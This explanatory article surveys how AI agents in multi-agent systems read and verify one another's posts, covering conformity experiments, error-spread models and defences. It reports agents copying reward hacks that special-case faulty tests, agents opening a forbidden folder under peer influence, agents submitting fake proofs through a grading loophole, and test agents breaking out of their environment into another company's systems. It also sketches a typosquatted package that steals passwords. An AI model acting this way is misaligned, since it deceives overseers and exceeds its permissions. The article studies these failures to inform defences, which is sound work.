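# Should AI agents check what other agents post before acting on it? Methods, costs and growth with the number of agents

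## What agents post to one another and what there is to check

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal someone has set. The tools may include a web browser, a program for running code or access to a company's files. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal. Several agents that work together form a multi-agent system. Each agent sees only part of the work, so they post information for one another about what is broken, what worked and what to do next.

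A post is any content that one agent leaves for others to read, such as a message, a forum entry, a file, a code change or a note in shared memory. The poster is the agent that wrote it, and the reader is the agent deciding whether to act on it. A check, or verification, is anything the reader does to test a post before relying on it.

*Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the security of multi-agent systems, includes "trust management" in its formal description of such systems. This is the part that determines whether an agent should accept an incoming message. According to the paper, it does nothing in most existing frameworks, and agents act directly on the messages they receive. The two frameworks cited for this date from 2023, so the claim may describe early systems better than some current products.

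Whether agents should check each other's posts has become a practical question because so many agents now work together. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the group of agents that found the proof had about 10,000 members running at once, and that the work on this problem took about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, an average of more than eight messages a second. A person reading one message a minute during ordinary working hours would need over twenty years to read them all, so only agents or software could have checked them as they were sent.

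The finished proof was easier to check. An AI model spent a further 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of an argument, and verifying it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Few of the things that agents tell one another can be tested so decisively.

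### The channels

The simplest channel is the direct message. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains how messages travel in an experimental feature of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, that runs several agents as a team. Each agent has a mailbox, a file on the user's computer. When the software reads the file, it checks the format of every entry and removes those that do not match. This removes garbled messages but does not stop false claims that are in the right format.

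The same teams also use a shared board, a list of tasks from which agents claim work. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) presents a system in which agents communicate only by reading from and writing to a common "blackboard". A few agents have housekeeping roles: one criticises, one looks for contradictions between entries, and one cleans up. Looking for contradictions can miss a shared error, which is a mistake that several agents make together because they have the same model, source or tool. If all the entries are wrong in the same way, they don't contradict one another.

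Agents also work on shared code, where they usually propose changes as "pull requests" that others can review before the changes become part of the program. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which up to 80 agents worked on one codebase this way.

Shared memory is less visible than direct messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent with a question searches its private notes and a common store, then works from everything that comes back. One agent can use another's finding without the two ever exchanging a message. The results mix the agent's own notes with those of other agents, and it can tell them apart only if the store keeps their provenance, which is the record of who produced a post, from what evidence, and who passed it on. According to *Memory in the Age of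 AI Agents* (2025), a survey, early systems gave each agent a separate memory and relied on messages, which led to repetition and high communication overhead. Common stores reduced the duplication, but the simple versions brought clutter, agents competing to write to the same place, and no control over which agents could read or write what.

When two notes in a common store conflict, the system needs a rule for choosing between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists several: the latest entry wins, the store keeps every version, some minimum number of agents must agree, the system weights each entry by its author's confidence, or one agent owns each region of the memory. None of these rules establishes that the chosen entry is true, and a vote among agents that share an error will confirm the error.

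Public knowledge bases, such as the one Stack Overflow (2026) opened to coding agents in June, let agents that work for different principals read one another's posts. An agent reading a post there may know nothing about the poster's instructions, software or motives.

Agents also learn from one another outside these channels. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes explicit communication, through messages, from implicit communication, in which an agent infers something from what others did or from the state of their shared environment. An agent that finds an old version of some software installed may conclude that another agent chose it for a reason, even though nobody posted a claim that it could check.

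### Problems, solutions and instructions

Posts carry three kinds of content: problems, solutions and instructions. An agent describing a problem claims that something is wrong or needs doing. An agent offering a solution claims that it works, and an agent giving an instruction asks the reader to act.

A false report of a problem wastes effort, since the reader looks for a fault that does not exist or "repairs" something that was working. A report that describes a real symptom but gives the wrong cause is more troublesome, because a reader who checks it sees the symptom, takes the whole report as confirmed and starts work on the wrong part of the system.

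Some solutions fail outright, and the reader finds out by trying them. Others work only under the poster's conditions, or seem to work because they hide the fault. For example, deleting a failing test makes a test run succeed.

An instruction is neither true nor false, so confirming every factual statement in a post does not show whether the reader should follow the post's instructions. For example, a post may say "Delete the old backups" because the disk is full. Even if the backups are old and the disk is full, the reader must not delete them if the poster has no authority over them or the principal wants to keep them.

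Instructions appear to be common where agents talk freely, although the evidence is rough. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found action-inducing language in 18.4% of 39,026 posts from Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. The study counted any post that contained at least one entry from a word list, which included "run", "use", "should" and "how to". This method will have picked up many harmless sentences, and it cannot show whether any agent followed instructions in the posts.

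Designers of earlier systems tried to keep the kinds apart by format. According to *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), KQML, the first language for communication between software agents, came out of research in the early 1990s. It separated the content of a communication from the message layer around it and drew on speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do with words, such as asserting, asking and ordering. Agents built on language models mostly write ordinary prose, in which one sentence can contain a problem report, a proposed solution and an instruction, so the reader has to separate them.

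### Four questions to ask of a post

- Who wrote it? This covers the poster's identity, and also whether the poster observed the thing itself or passed on what another agent had written.
- Is it true, or does it work? For a problem, the reader wants to know whether the fault exists and has the stated cause. For a solution, the test is whether it works in the reader's own circumstances.
- May I act on it? The answer depends on what the reader's principal has allowed, what the action would affect and whether the poster has any standing to ask for it.
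- Does it still hold now? Software, prices and permissions change, and a post normally stays where it is when they do.

A post that passes one of these checks may still fail the others. A reliable agent can be wrong, and an impostor can post a correct fix to gain trust. Even when a claim is true, current and from a known source, the agent reading it may lack permission to take the action it recommends.

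Signs that work has been checked can also be misleading. In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate in planning mode sends its finished plan to the lead agent for approval. Anthropic notes that the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it, though the usual permission prompts still apply to the teammate's edits and commands. Another agent that saw the word "approved" could assume that somebody had read the plan.

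### An example: the library fix

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add a feature to its online shop. The agent tries to build the program (turn its source code into something that runs), but the build stops with an error. On a shared board, it finds a post in which another agent says that the latest release of one library, ready-made code that the program uses, causes the error, and that a given command fixes it by installing the previous release.

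The post is short, yet it contains a problem (the library breaks the build), a solution (the command repairs it) and, in effect, an instruction to run the command. Before relying on it, the reader would have to find out:

- whether the agent named as the poster really wrote the post, and whether that agent watched the build fail and recover or copied the advice from elsewhere;
- whether the reader's own project uses the release in question and stops with the same error;
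- whether the build succeeds after the command when nothing else has changed, and whether the rest of the program still works;
- what else the command does, and whether the company allows the agent to change library versions;
- whether the library's maintainers have since repaired the latest release, and whether the previous one is still safe to use.

The post could be bad in at least three ways. It might be an honest mistake. Suppose the poster ran the command and, in the same step, deleted leftover files from an earlier build. Deleting the files fixed the problem, but the poster credited the command.

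A post might also be correct on Monday but out of date by Wednesday, when the maintainers announce a security flaw in the release it recommends and publish a repaired one. A reader who follows the advice on Friday installs the flawed release.

A malicious version of the command installs a package whose name differs by one letter from the real library's. The package does everything the library does, so the build succeeds, but it also copies the company's passwords to a stranger.

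The obvious check is to run the command and see whether the build succeeds. This catches the honest mistake if the reader has the same leftover files, because the build will keep failing. It misses the stale post because the old release still builds. It also misses the malicious post, because the build succeeds, and running the command does what the attacker wanted. A reader could limit the damage by running the test in a sealed-off copy of the project that contains no passwords, but would still need to examine the command itself to detect the trick.

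### How to describe the quality of a check

A check's catch rate is the share of bad posts it detects, and its false alarm rate is the share of good posts it rejects. The table below uses invented counts for 1,000 posts, including 50 bad ones, that propose fixes like the one above.

| | Bad posts | Good posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check rejects | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Check accepts | 10 | 855 | 865 |
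| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The check catches 40 of the 50 bad posts, a catch rate of 80%, and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 good posts, a false alarm rate of 10%. Bad posts make up 5% of all posts before the check and about 1.2% of those that pass it.

Both numbers are necessary, because a reader that rejects every post has a perfect catch rate but learns nothing from other agents. Even with a fairly low false alarm rate, 95 of the 135 rejected posts in the table are good, because there are many more good posts than bad ones. The catch rate also depends on what is wrong with the bad posts. Running the build might catch nearly all 50 of them if they were all honest mistakes, but might catch none if they were all stale.

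Checks also take time, which can lower throughput, the amount of work a group of agents finishes per unit of time. At one minute each, checking all 1,000 posts would take nearly 17 hours of agent time. A spot check takes less time because it covers only a randomly chosen fraction of posts. Checking one post in ten would take about an hour and 40 minutes and would stop, on average, 4 of the 50 bad posts.

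## How readily current agents believe and copy one another

Agents often have no instructions about how far to trust the other agents whose posts they read. In experiments published in 2026, the behavior of agents without such instructions differed widely between models. Agents that resist another agent's argument may still copy its actions.

### Spotting an unreliable source

Anthropic tested whether its Claude models notice that one of their sources is lying. In each run, a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a situation it cannot see, such as which route to take. Its only information comes from four "scouts", whose reports the researchers scripted. The scouts cover overlapping parts of the situation, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it can work this out because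 a false report will eventually contradict an honest one.

The researchers compared the listener with two simple policies. The first, "trust everyone", averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. The second, "learn who lies", ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it.

Suppose traffic moves at 30 km/h on the coast road and 40 km/h on the inland road. Two honest scouts report 30 for the coast road and the liar reports 90, while all three report 40 for the inland road. An agent using "trust everyone" averages the coast road reports to get 50, so it picks the coast road, which is slower. An agent using "learn who lies" ignores the 90 and picks the inland road.

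As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better, and the ranking was the same in all four scenarios Anthropic tried.

The listener can catch this liar without an outside test, just by comparing the reports it already holds and remembering who was wrong. This is easier with four fixed sources than on a public forum, where a reader may never meet the same poster twice.

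### Listening to the one who knows

A second Anthropic experiment uses a design that psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, but individual agents also hold facts that no other agent has, and these should lead the group to the right one. For example, all four might know that one job applicant claims more experience, while only one knows that the claim is false.

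Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option by majority in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups built on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Tossing a coin would have been right 50% of the time, so most models did worse after discussing the evidence than if they had chosen at random.

The score doesn't show where the discussions went wrong. The agent with the decisive fact may never have mentioned it, or may have stopped raising it once the others seemed to agree with one another. Or the others may have read it and voted with the group anyway. Telling agents to trust their peers more would help only in the last case.

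### Why no single level of trust works

In the scout experiment, the report that disagrees with the rest is a lie, so an agent that always sides with the majority will choose the right road. The same agent will choose the wrong applicant in the hidden profile, where the fact that points away from the consensus is the one that matters. An agent that lets one surprising report overturn everything else will choose the wrong road and the right applicant. Anthropic concludes that making an agent more sceptical in general would fix one problem and worsen the other. Mythos 5 led in both experiments, so a model can improve at both, presumably by getting better at telling the two situations apart.

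*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured the same trade-off in 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that several peers all disagreed with it. The peers were lines of text written by the researchers. The questions came from the standard tests MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge), GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science) and SimpleQA (short factual answers without options).

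| Test | Gave up a right answer for the peers' wrong one | Replaced a wrong answer with the peers' right one |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 71.0% | 94.3% |

Models deferred most where they were least able to check an answer themselves. Some of the right answers they gave up were lucky guesses, but guessing does not explain all of them. Models were more likely to know the answers they kept after one peer gave a wrong answer, yet they still gave up 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA when a unanimous group disagreed.

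Peers who said they were certain persuaded models less than peers who simply gave an answer. Peers who added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive, even though the reason supported a wrong answer.

Hussain and Nielbo then tried five ways of prompting models to resist wrong peers. Wherever a prompt clearly helped models keep right answers, it also made them reject more corrections. The strongest prompt, which asked the model to reflect, kept an extra 7.9 right answers in every hundred on MMLU but lost 15.3 corrections in every hundred. The researchers wrote one prompt to avoid this by telling the model to decide on the merits, but it had the same defect. The conversation looks the same to the model whether the group is right or wrong.

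Models that reasoned step by step before answering kept more right answers (up 7.2 percentage points) and accepted more corrections (up 9.6 points) in MMLU subjects such as mathematics, where they could work out the answer. Reasoning made little difference in subjects that depend on memory. An agent needs evidence that does not come from its peers, such as the result of a check, to become more sceptical of bad posts without also rejecting good ones. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking something up or running a tool would help with a wider range of questions than reasoning does, but they have not tested this.

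Smaller models may be worse at telling good advice from bad. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four small models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, by showing them answers from six peers who were either unanimous or split. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when the peers were unanimous and wrong, compared with 15.6% when the peers were split. They corrected only 51.5% of their wrong answers when the peers were unanimous and right, compared with 32.7% when the peers were split. Part of this gap may arise because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. These figures are also averages across models that varied widely, with one abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and another 18.4%.

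### Following the crowd

Agents may also see how many others have endorsed something. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such counts by adapting a well-known experiment on people. Agents looked at the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations, each agent chose without knowing what the others had done. In others, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, and in half of these populations the most popular songs were also listed first. The study used 13 models and 168,480 agents.

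The researchers measured herding by comparing each song's share of the recommendations when agents saw the counts (p) with its share when they did not (q). They summed p × log(p/q) over all the songs. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the shares are identical and increases as they differ more.

The counts changed what every model recommended. The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in the original experiment with counts alone, and about four times with the ordered list. For all 13 models, when the list was ordered, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents choosing alone did.

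In 15 of 16 human populations, popularity moved back towards what listeners liked independently, but the models showed no consistent recovery. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was ordered, but less herding did not ensure that a population recovered from a bad start.

The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to music while the models read lyrics. A song recommendation also has no correct answer, so although the experiment shows that agents give weight to popularity, it cannot show how often they would endorse broken code because others had done so.

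Whether an agent shares a post depends on how many of its contacts have shared it, as well as on the proportion. In an experiment on simulated social networks, *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but did so far more often when 20 of its 100 contacts had. If agents treat posts on a large forum in the same way, a bad post there could look convincing to an agent even when most other readers have ignored it.

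Copying others can also be useful. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study in which agents chose between two meaningless options after seeing what the others had chosen. Copying is a sensible way to agree in this case, just as drivers need to keep to the same side of the road. According to a press release on the study, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, simpler models could agree in groups of about 30 and the best in groups of up to 1,000. More capable models therefore seem better at agreeing when any choice will do, and in the song experiment they were also better at keeping to their own judgment.

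### Copying a cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents see a teammate break a rule. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, where each working session of a model counts as one agent. About four-fifths of them ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed, or it could cheat by writing code that checked for the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a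 good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software normally labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed them, so it accepted cheating solutions and rejected correct ones.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With a single accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, up from 9% without it, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58%, up from 17%.

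Teams also produced their own cheats. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so it evidently understood the problem and chose not to exploit it. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, so the result may not extend to others. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found the opposite order between the two companies, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats from teammates'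 code far more often than GPT-5.5. Hu and colleagues also found that agents based on small open-weight models could lead stronger models to cheat, so a team that includes weaker agents may be unsafe even if its best member is reliable.

### Why a correct verdict is not enough

Vaid varied what the record said about a cheat. The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

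| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no sentence about acceptance | 6% |
| Cheat labelled "accepted" | 96% |
| Cheat labelled "accepted", then a line saying an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| Cheat with no label and no sentence about acceptance | 64% |
| Cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The last row comes from an experiment in which an AI reviewer read the code instead of relying on the tests. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The experiment did not include a comparison group of agents that saw no cheat, so it is unclear how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway. The 6% in the first row suggests that most would not have.

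A cheat probably spreads for two reasons. Seeing a cheat accepted suggests to agents that the team allows cheating, and they often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. The cheat also shows them how to pass a test that cannot be passed without cheating. Rejecting the cheat removes the apparent permission but leaves working code to copy. When Vaid showed lone agents a cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

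The same could happen with the library fix on the shared board. If a reviewer marks the post as rejected but leaves the command in place, an agent whose build keeps failing may still try it. Correctly rejecting a bad post does not undo its effect on agents that have already read it, so it may matter whether the check happens before other agents can read the post. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

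Warnings from honest agents helped, especially when they came early. When the record had no labels, a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two warnings. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The location of the warning also mattered, and in such a record a note above an honest agent's own code had almost no effect.

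Vaid also tested larger groups, in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the overall share reached only 12%. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task. The theory of information cascades addresses how such chains of copying form.

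The effect could outlast the task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%. Starting again with a new agent may therefore remove much of the influence of a bad post.

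### Arguments and examples

*Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes a related experiment by Check Point, a cybersecurity company with a commercial interest in the risks of AI agents. Laurmaa is an engineer there. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. The correct response was to report the obstacle and request help. Scripted updates from ten teammates appeared on a shared board, which the agent saw before every step.

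Teammates' arguments for opening the folder made the agent less likely to break the rule. It broke the rule in 33% of runs without such arguments, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17% when a teammate asked it to return a favour.

The agent responded very differently when teammates first promised to obey the rule and later reported that they had changed their minds and opened the folder. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to join them. With no such reversals the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs, and with eight it did so in 98%. (Check Point ran this as a separate series, which had its own starting rate.)

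Agents do not simply ignore what their peers say and copy what they do. When teammates insisted that the restriction had gone, they also claimed that several of them had read the file, yet the agent became less likely to follow. The pressure may have made it more cautious, whereas a quiet change of mind did not. Whether agents obey direct commands from their peers is a separate question.

In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave its teammates' behaviour as a reason. A person reading its explanations would have missed the teammates' influence, which the experiment shows was strong.

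### From the laboratory to deployed systems

These experiments make some failures more likely than they would be in ordinary work. Vaid's agents faced a test that no honest solution could pass, and Check Point adjusted its scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. Scripted peers can agree with one another more than real ones do. Many of the populations were copies of one model, while deployed agents often have different instructions, histories and makers. Anthropic expects these differences to make agents outside the laboratory behave in more varied ways, although still more alike than people in the same situation.

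The four models in the study by Qu and colleagues are small, date from 2024 or earlier, and had no tools for checking an answer. More capable models did better in both the scout and song experiments, so the worst figures probably overstate the problem for the best current agents. But many organisations use smaller models to save money, and the older results may be more relevant to them.

Judging which posts to trust can also be harder in deployment than in the laboratory. The lying scout kept lying at the same rate under the same identity, but an attacker can build a good reputation before lying or return under a new name. Deployed agents also read far more posts, over longer periods, than the agents in most of these studies.

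Agents that write their own messages have behaved similarly. Renascence's *Deepmind put 100 AI agents in a room* (2026) gives a second-hand account of an experiment in which 100 Gemini agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a loophole in the grading, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" every remaining problem with fake proofs. Some agents protested and organised boycotts, but they had no way to enforce the rules.

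Peer influence may also have played a part in a real incident, outside any planned study. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Laurmaa reports that hundreds of them had been leaving notes for one another in a shared software cache. One agent recognised that the break-in went beyond its task, but wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One message is not enough to tell whether the agent would have stopped without its peers, but the situation closely resembles the experiments, because the task was impossible and other agents were already breaking the rule.

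The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 models and found that, when a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, the share of correct MMLU answers a model abandoned ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. A model's size did not predict its rate. Even the model that held to its correct answers most often on the multiple-choice tests abandoned 63% of them on SimpleQA. To learn how readily its agents will believe a bad post, an organisation has to test the models it uses on the kind of work they do, with other agents' posts in view.

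## How one unchecked error spreads

When an agent acts on a bad post, the error can end up in whatever the agent produces next. How far the error spreads depends on how the agents are connected. It can pass down a chain of agents that build on one another's work, or multiply across a network of agents that repost what they read. It can also persist when agents make choices one after another, because each agent gives weight to earlier choices.

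### Along a chain

In a chain, each agent starts from what the previous one produced. One agent applies the library fix from the shared board, a second builds a feature on the old release, and a third writes tests for that feature. Suppose each step introduces an error with probability p and no later step repairs it. All n steps are then free of errors with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

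If each step has a p = 2% chance of error, independent of the others, and any one error makes the team's result wrong, then the chance of a wrong result after 20 steps is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

If a check at every step catches 80% of errors and the agents correct all the errors it catches, p falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one error in 20 steps falls to about 8%.

| Steps in the chain | No checks | Check with an 80% catch rate at each step |
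|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 8% |
| 50 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 33% |

A checked chain of 100 steps is about as risky as an unchecked chain of 20.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Shared errors break this assumption. The chance of at least one error in the unchecked 20-step chain can range from 2%, if all the steps always go wrong together, to 40%, if no two ever do. When errors cluster, more runs are error-free than the formula predicts, but a bad run contains many errors.

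A second check helps less when it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose a second checker, also with an 80% catch rate, looks at every step. If it misses different things from the first, only 4% of errors pass both, and the chance of an error in 20 steps drops from 8% to 1.6%. If both checkers run on the same model and overlook the same things, the chance stays at 8%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives limits on how far combining signals in this way can suppress errors, allowing for correlation between the signals.

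An error can also become more convincing as it passes from agent to agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found substantial evidence. Anyone who saw only the final probability would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Across a network

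Many agents can read the same post on a shared board. If six agents read a bad post and each has a 30% chance of acting on it and reposting it, the post produces an average of 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 new bad posts. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. Rounds of reposting grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. At 1.8, a single bad post leads on average to about 19 new ones in the fifth round and about 40 over all five rounds.

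If every reader runs a check with catch rate c, the number of new bad posts falls to 1.8 × (1 − c). This is below 1 when c exceeds 1 − 1/1.8, or about 44%. For any R above 1, c has to exceed 1 − 1/R to keep this number below 1.

A check that only just passes this threshold still allows many bad posts. When R is below 1, one bad post leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) bad posts, counting itself. A catch rate of 50% lowers R to 0.9, which gives an average of 10 bad posts. A catch rate of 80% lowers it to 0.36, which gives fewer than 2. These rates assume that every reader runs the check. If only half of them run the 80% check, the overall catch rate falls to 40% and the number of bad posts keeps growing.

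Even without checks, about 19% of bad posts in this example die out by chance, usually because none of the first six readers acts on them. An organisation that has seen a few bad posts die out could easily overestimate how careful its agents are.

The calculation assumes that six new agents read every post. In a closed team, growth slows as posts reach agents that have already seen the claim. But an agent that sees the same claim from several posters may be more likely to believe it. The 30% figure also varies with the task. In Vaid's networks, cheating spread on one problem but never appeared on another.

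### An attempt to measure the reproduction number

In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) estimated R for groups of agents answering factual questions. A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported claim by an AI model. The main experiments used 1,317 questions and six agents built on three different models. The agents answered in five rounds, and from the second round on they could see their neighbours' previous answers. In some runs, Jamshidi made one or two agents plant false claims.

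Jamshidi estimates R from a formula for the probability that one agent adopts another's claim, rather than by counting reposts. The probability rises with the poster's confidence and its influence in the network, and falls as the two agents disagree more. Jamshidi adds up these probabilities over all the agents that a given agent might copy, then averages the totals across the group. If each of six agents had a 20% chance of adopting a claim from each of the other five, R would be 5 × 0.2 = 1.

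Under attack and without a defence, R was 1.08, so false claims slowly multiplied. R was lower (0.86) when the agents formed a ring and heard only from their neighbours, and higher (1.21) when a few well-connected agents acted as hubs. It also rose with group size, from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with twelve. The threshold formula implies that a catch rate of about 7% would stop growth when R is 1.08, and about 24% when R is 1.31, both far below the 44% in the invented example.

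Jamshidi's defence has three parts:

- An outside verifier judges each claim.
- Agents whose claims often fail lose influence. Each agent's weight is 1/(1 + λH), where H is the share of its claims that the verifier judged false and λ sets how severe the penalty is. If λ were 5, an agent with 20% false claims would have half the weight of an agent with none.
- The software cuts off any agent whose share of false claims exceeds a limit.

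Together these lowered R from 1.08 to 0.81 and the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%, while using about 10% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The verifier alone lowered the share to 8.9%, which is well over half of the total reduction. The best limit for cutting agents off was 20%. A limit of 10% left fewer false claims but also fewer correct answers, because it cut off nearly two of the six agents on average.

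To find out how accurate the verifier had to be, Jamshidi altered some of its verdicts at random. With 20% of them altered, R was 0.97, just below the threshold. With 30% altered, R was 1.07 and 11.9% of claims were false, about the same as with no defence. The unaltered verifier agreed with human judges on 92.7% of a sample of 1,000 claims, so it could have made somewhat more errors without the defence failing.

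But a verifier's random mistakes do less harm than mistakes it shares with the agents. A verifier with the same false belief as the agents will approve the same false claim every time it appears. In Jamshidi's main comparison of attacks, the worst results came from biasing the verifier towards accepting false claims, which raised R to 1.21 without the defence and 0.91 with it.

The comparisons in this study are more informative than the exact values. Jamshidi gives an R of 0.34 even for a single agent, which has no peers to pass a claim to. With an R of 0.81, the share of false claims still grew by 8% between the first round and the last, presumably because agents kept making new mistakes while old ones faded.

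### In a sequence of choices

Agents can end up agreeing on a wrong answer even when they weigh all the evidence correctly instead of reposting claims without thinking. Hashemi and colleagues, who ran the song experiment, trace this idea to two 1992 economics papers: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch that describes "informational cascades".

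Suppose agents choose, one after another, between fix A and fix B. Only one works, and before any tests, both are equally likely to be the right one. Each agent runs a quick test that points to the right fix 70% of the time. It can see which fix each earlier agent chose, but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

1. The first agent has only its own test, so it follows it.
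2. The second agent also follows its own test. If the test agrees with the first agent's choice, there is nothing to decide, and if it disagrees, the evidence is balanced. Both choices so far therefore reveal what the tests showed.
3. Suppose both agents chose A. If the third agent's test points to B, the evidence is two to one for A, so it chooses A. It would have chosen A whatever its test showed, which means that its choice tells the fourth agent nothing.
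4. The fourth agent is in exactly the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. They all choose A.

This is an information cascade. If the first two agents choose differently, their tests cancel out and the third agent starts afresh.

The first two tests are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In the remaining 42% of cases, the process starts again. A pair eventually agrees, so the share of sequences that lock into the wrong fix is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%.

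This is better than the 30% error rate of an agent working alone, but it never improves. The evidence stops accumulating after an average of three or four agents, so a fix that a thousand agents have chosen is no more likely to work than one that four have chosen. If 25 agents had instead posted their test results and followed the majority result, they would have been wrong less than 2% of the time.

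Agents that defer more lock into the wrong fix more often. This would happen in about 25% of sequences if agents tossed a coin whenever the evidence was balanced, and in 30% if the second agent copied the first.

Agents may also overestimate how strong the evidence is. Two matching tests favour A by odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. An agent that sees ten matching choices and treats them as ten independent tests will put the odds at about 4,800 to 1. Showing agents how many others have used a fix makes this mistake more likely.

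The song experiment fits this theory. Hashemi and colleagues ran eight separate populations of each model for each way of showing the counts. The populations came to favour different songs, and the differences were far larger than those that arise by chance when agents choose alone. The models that did not reason before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as people.

### What an agent's own check adds for later agents

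A cascade starts because agents can see one another's choices but not the evidence for them. So whether a check helps later agents depends on what the checking agent posts about it.

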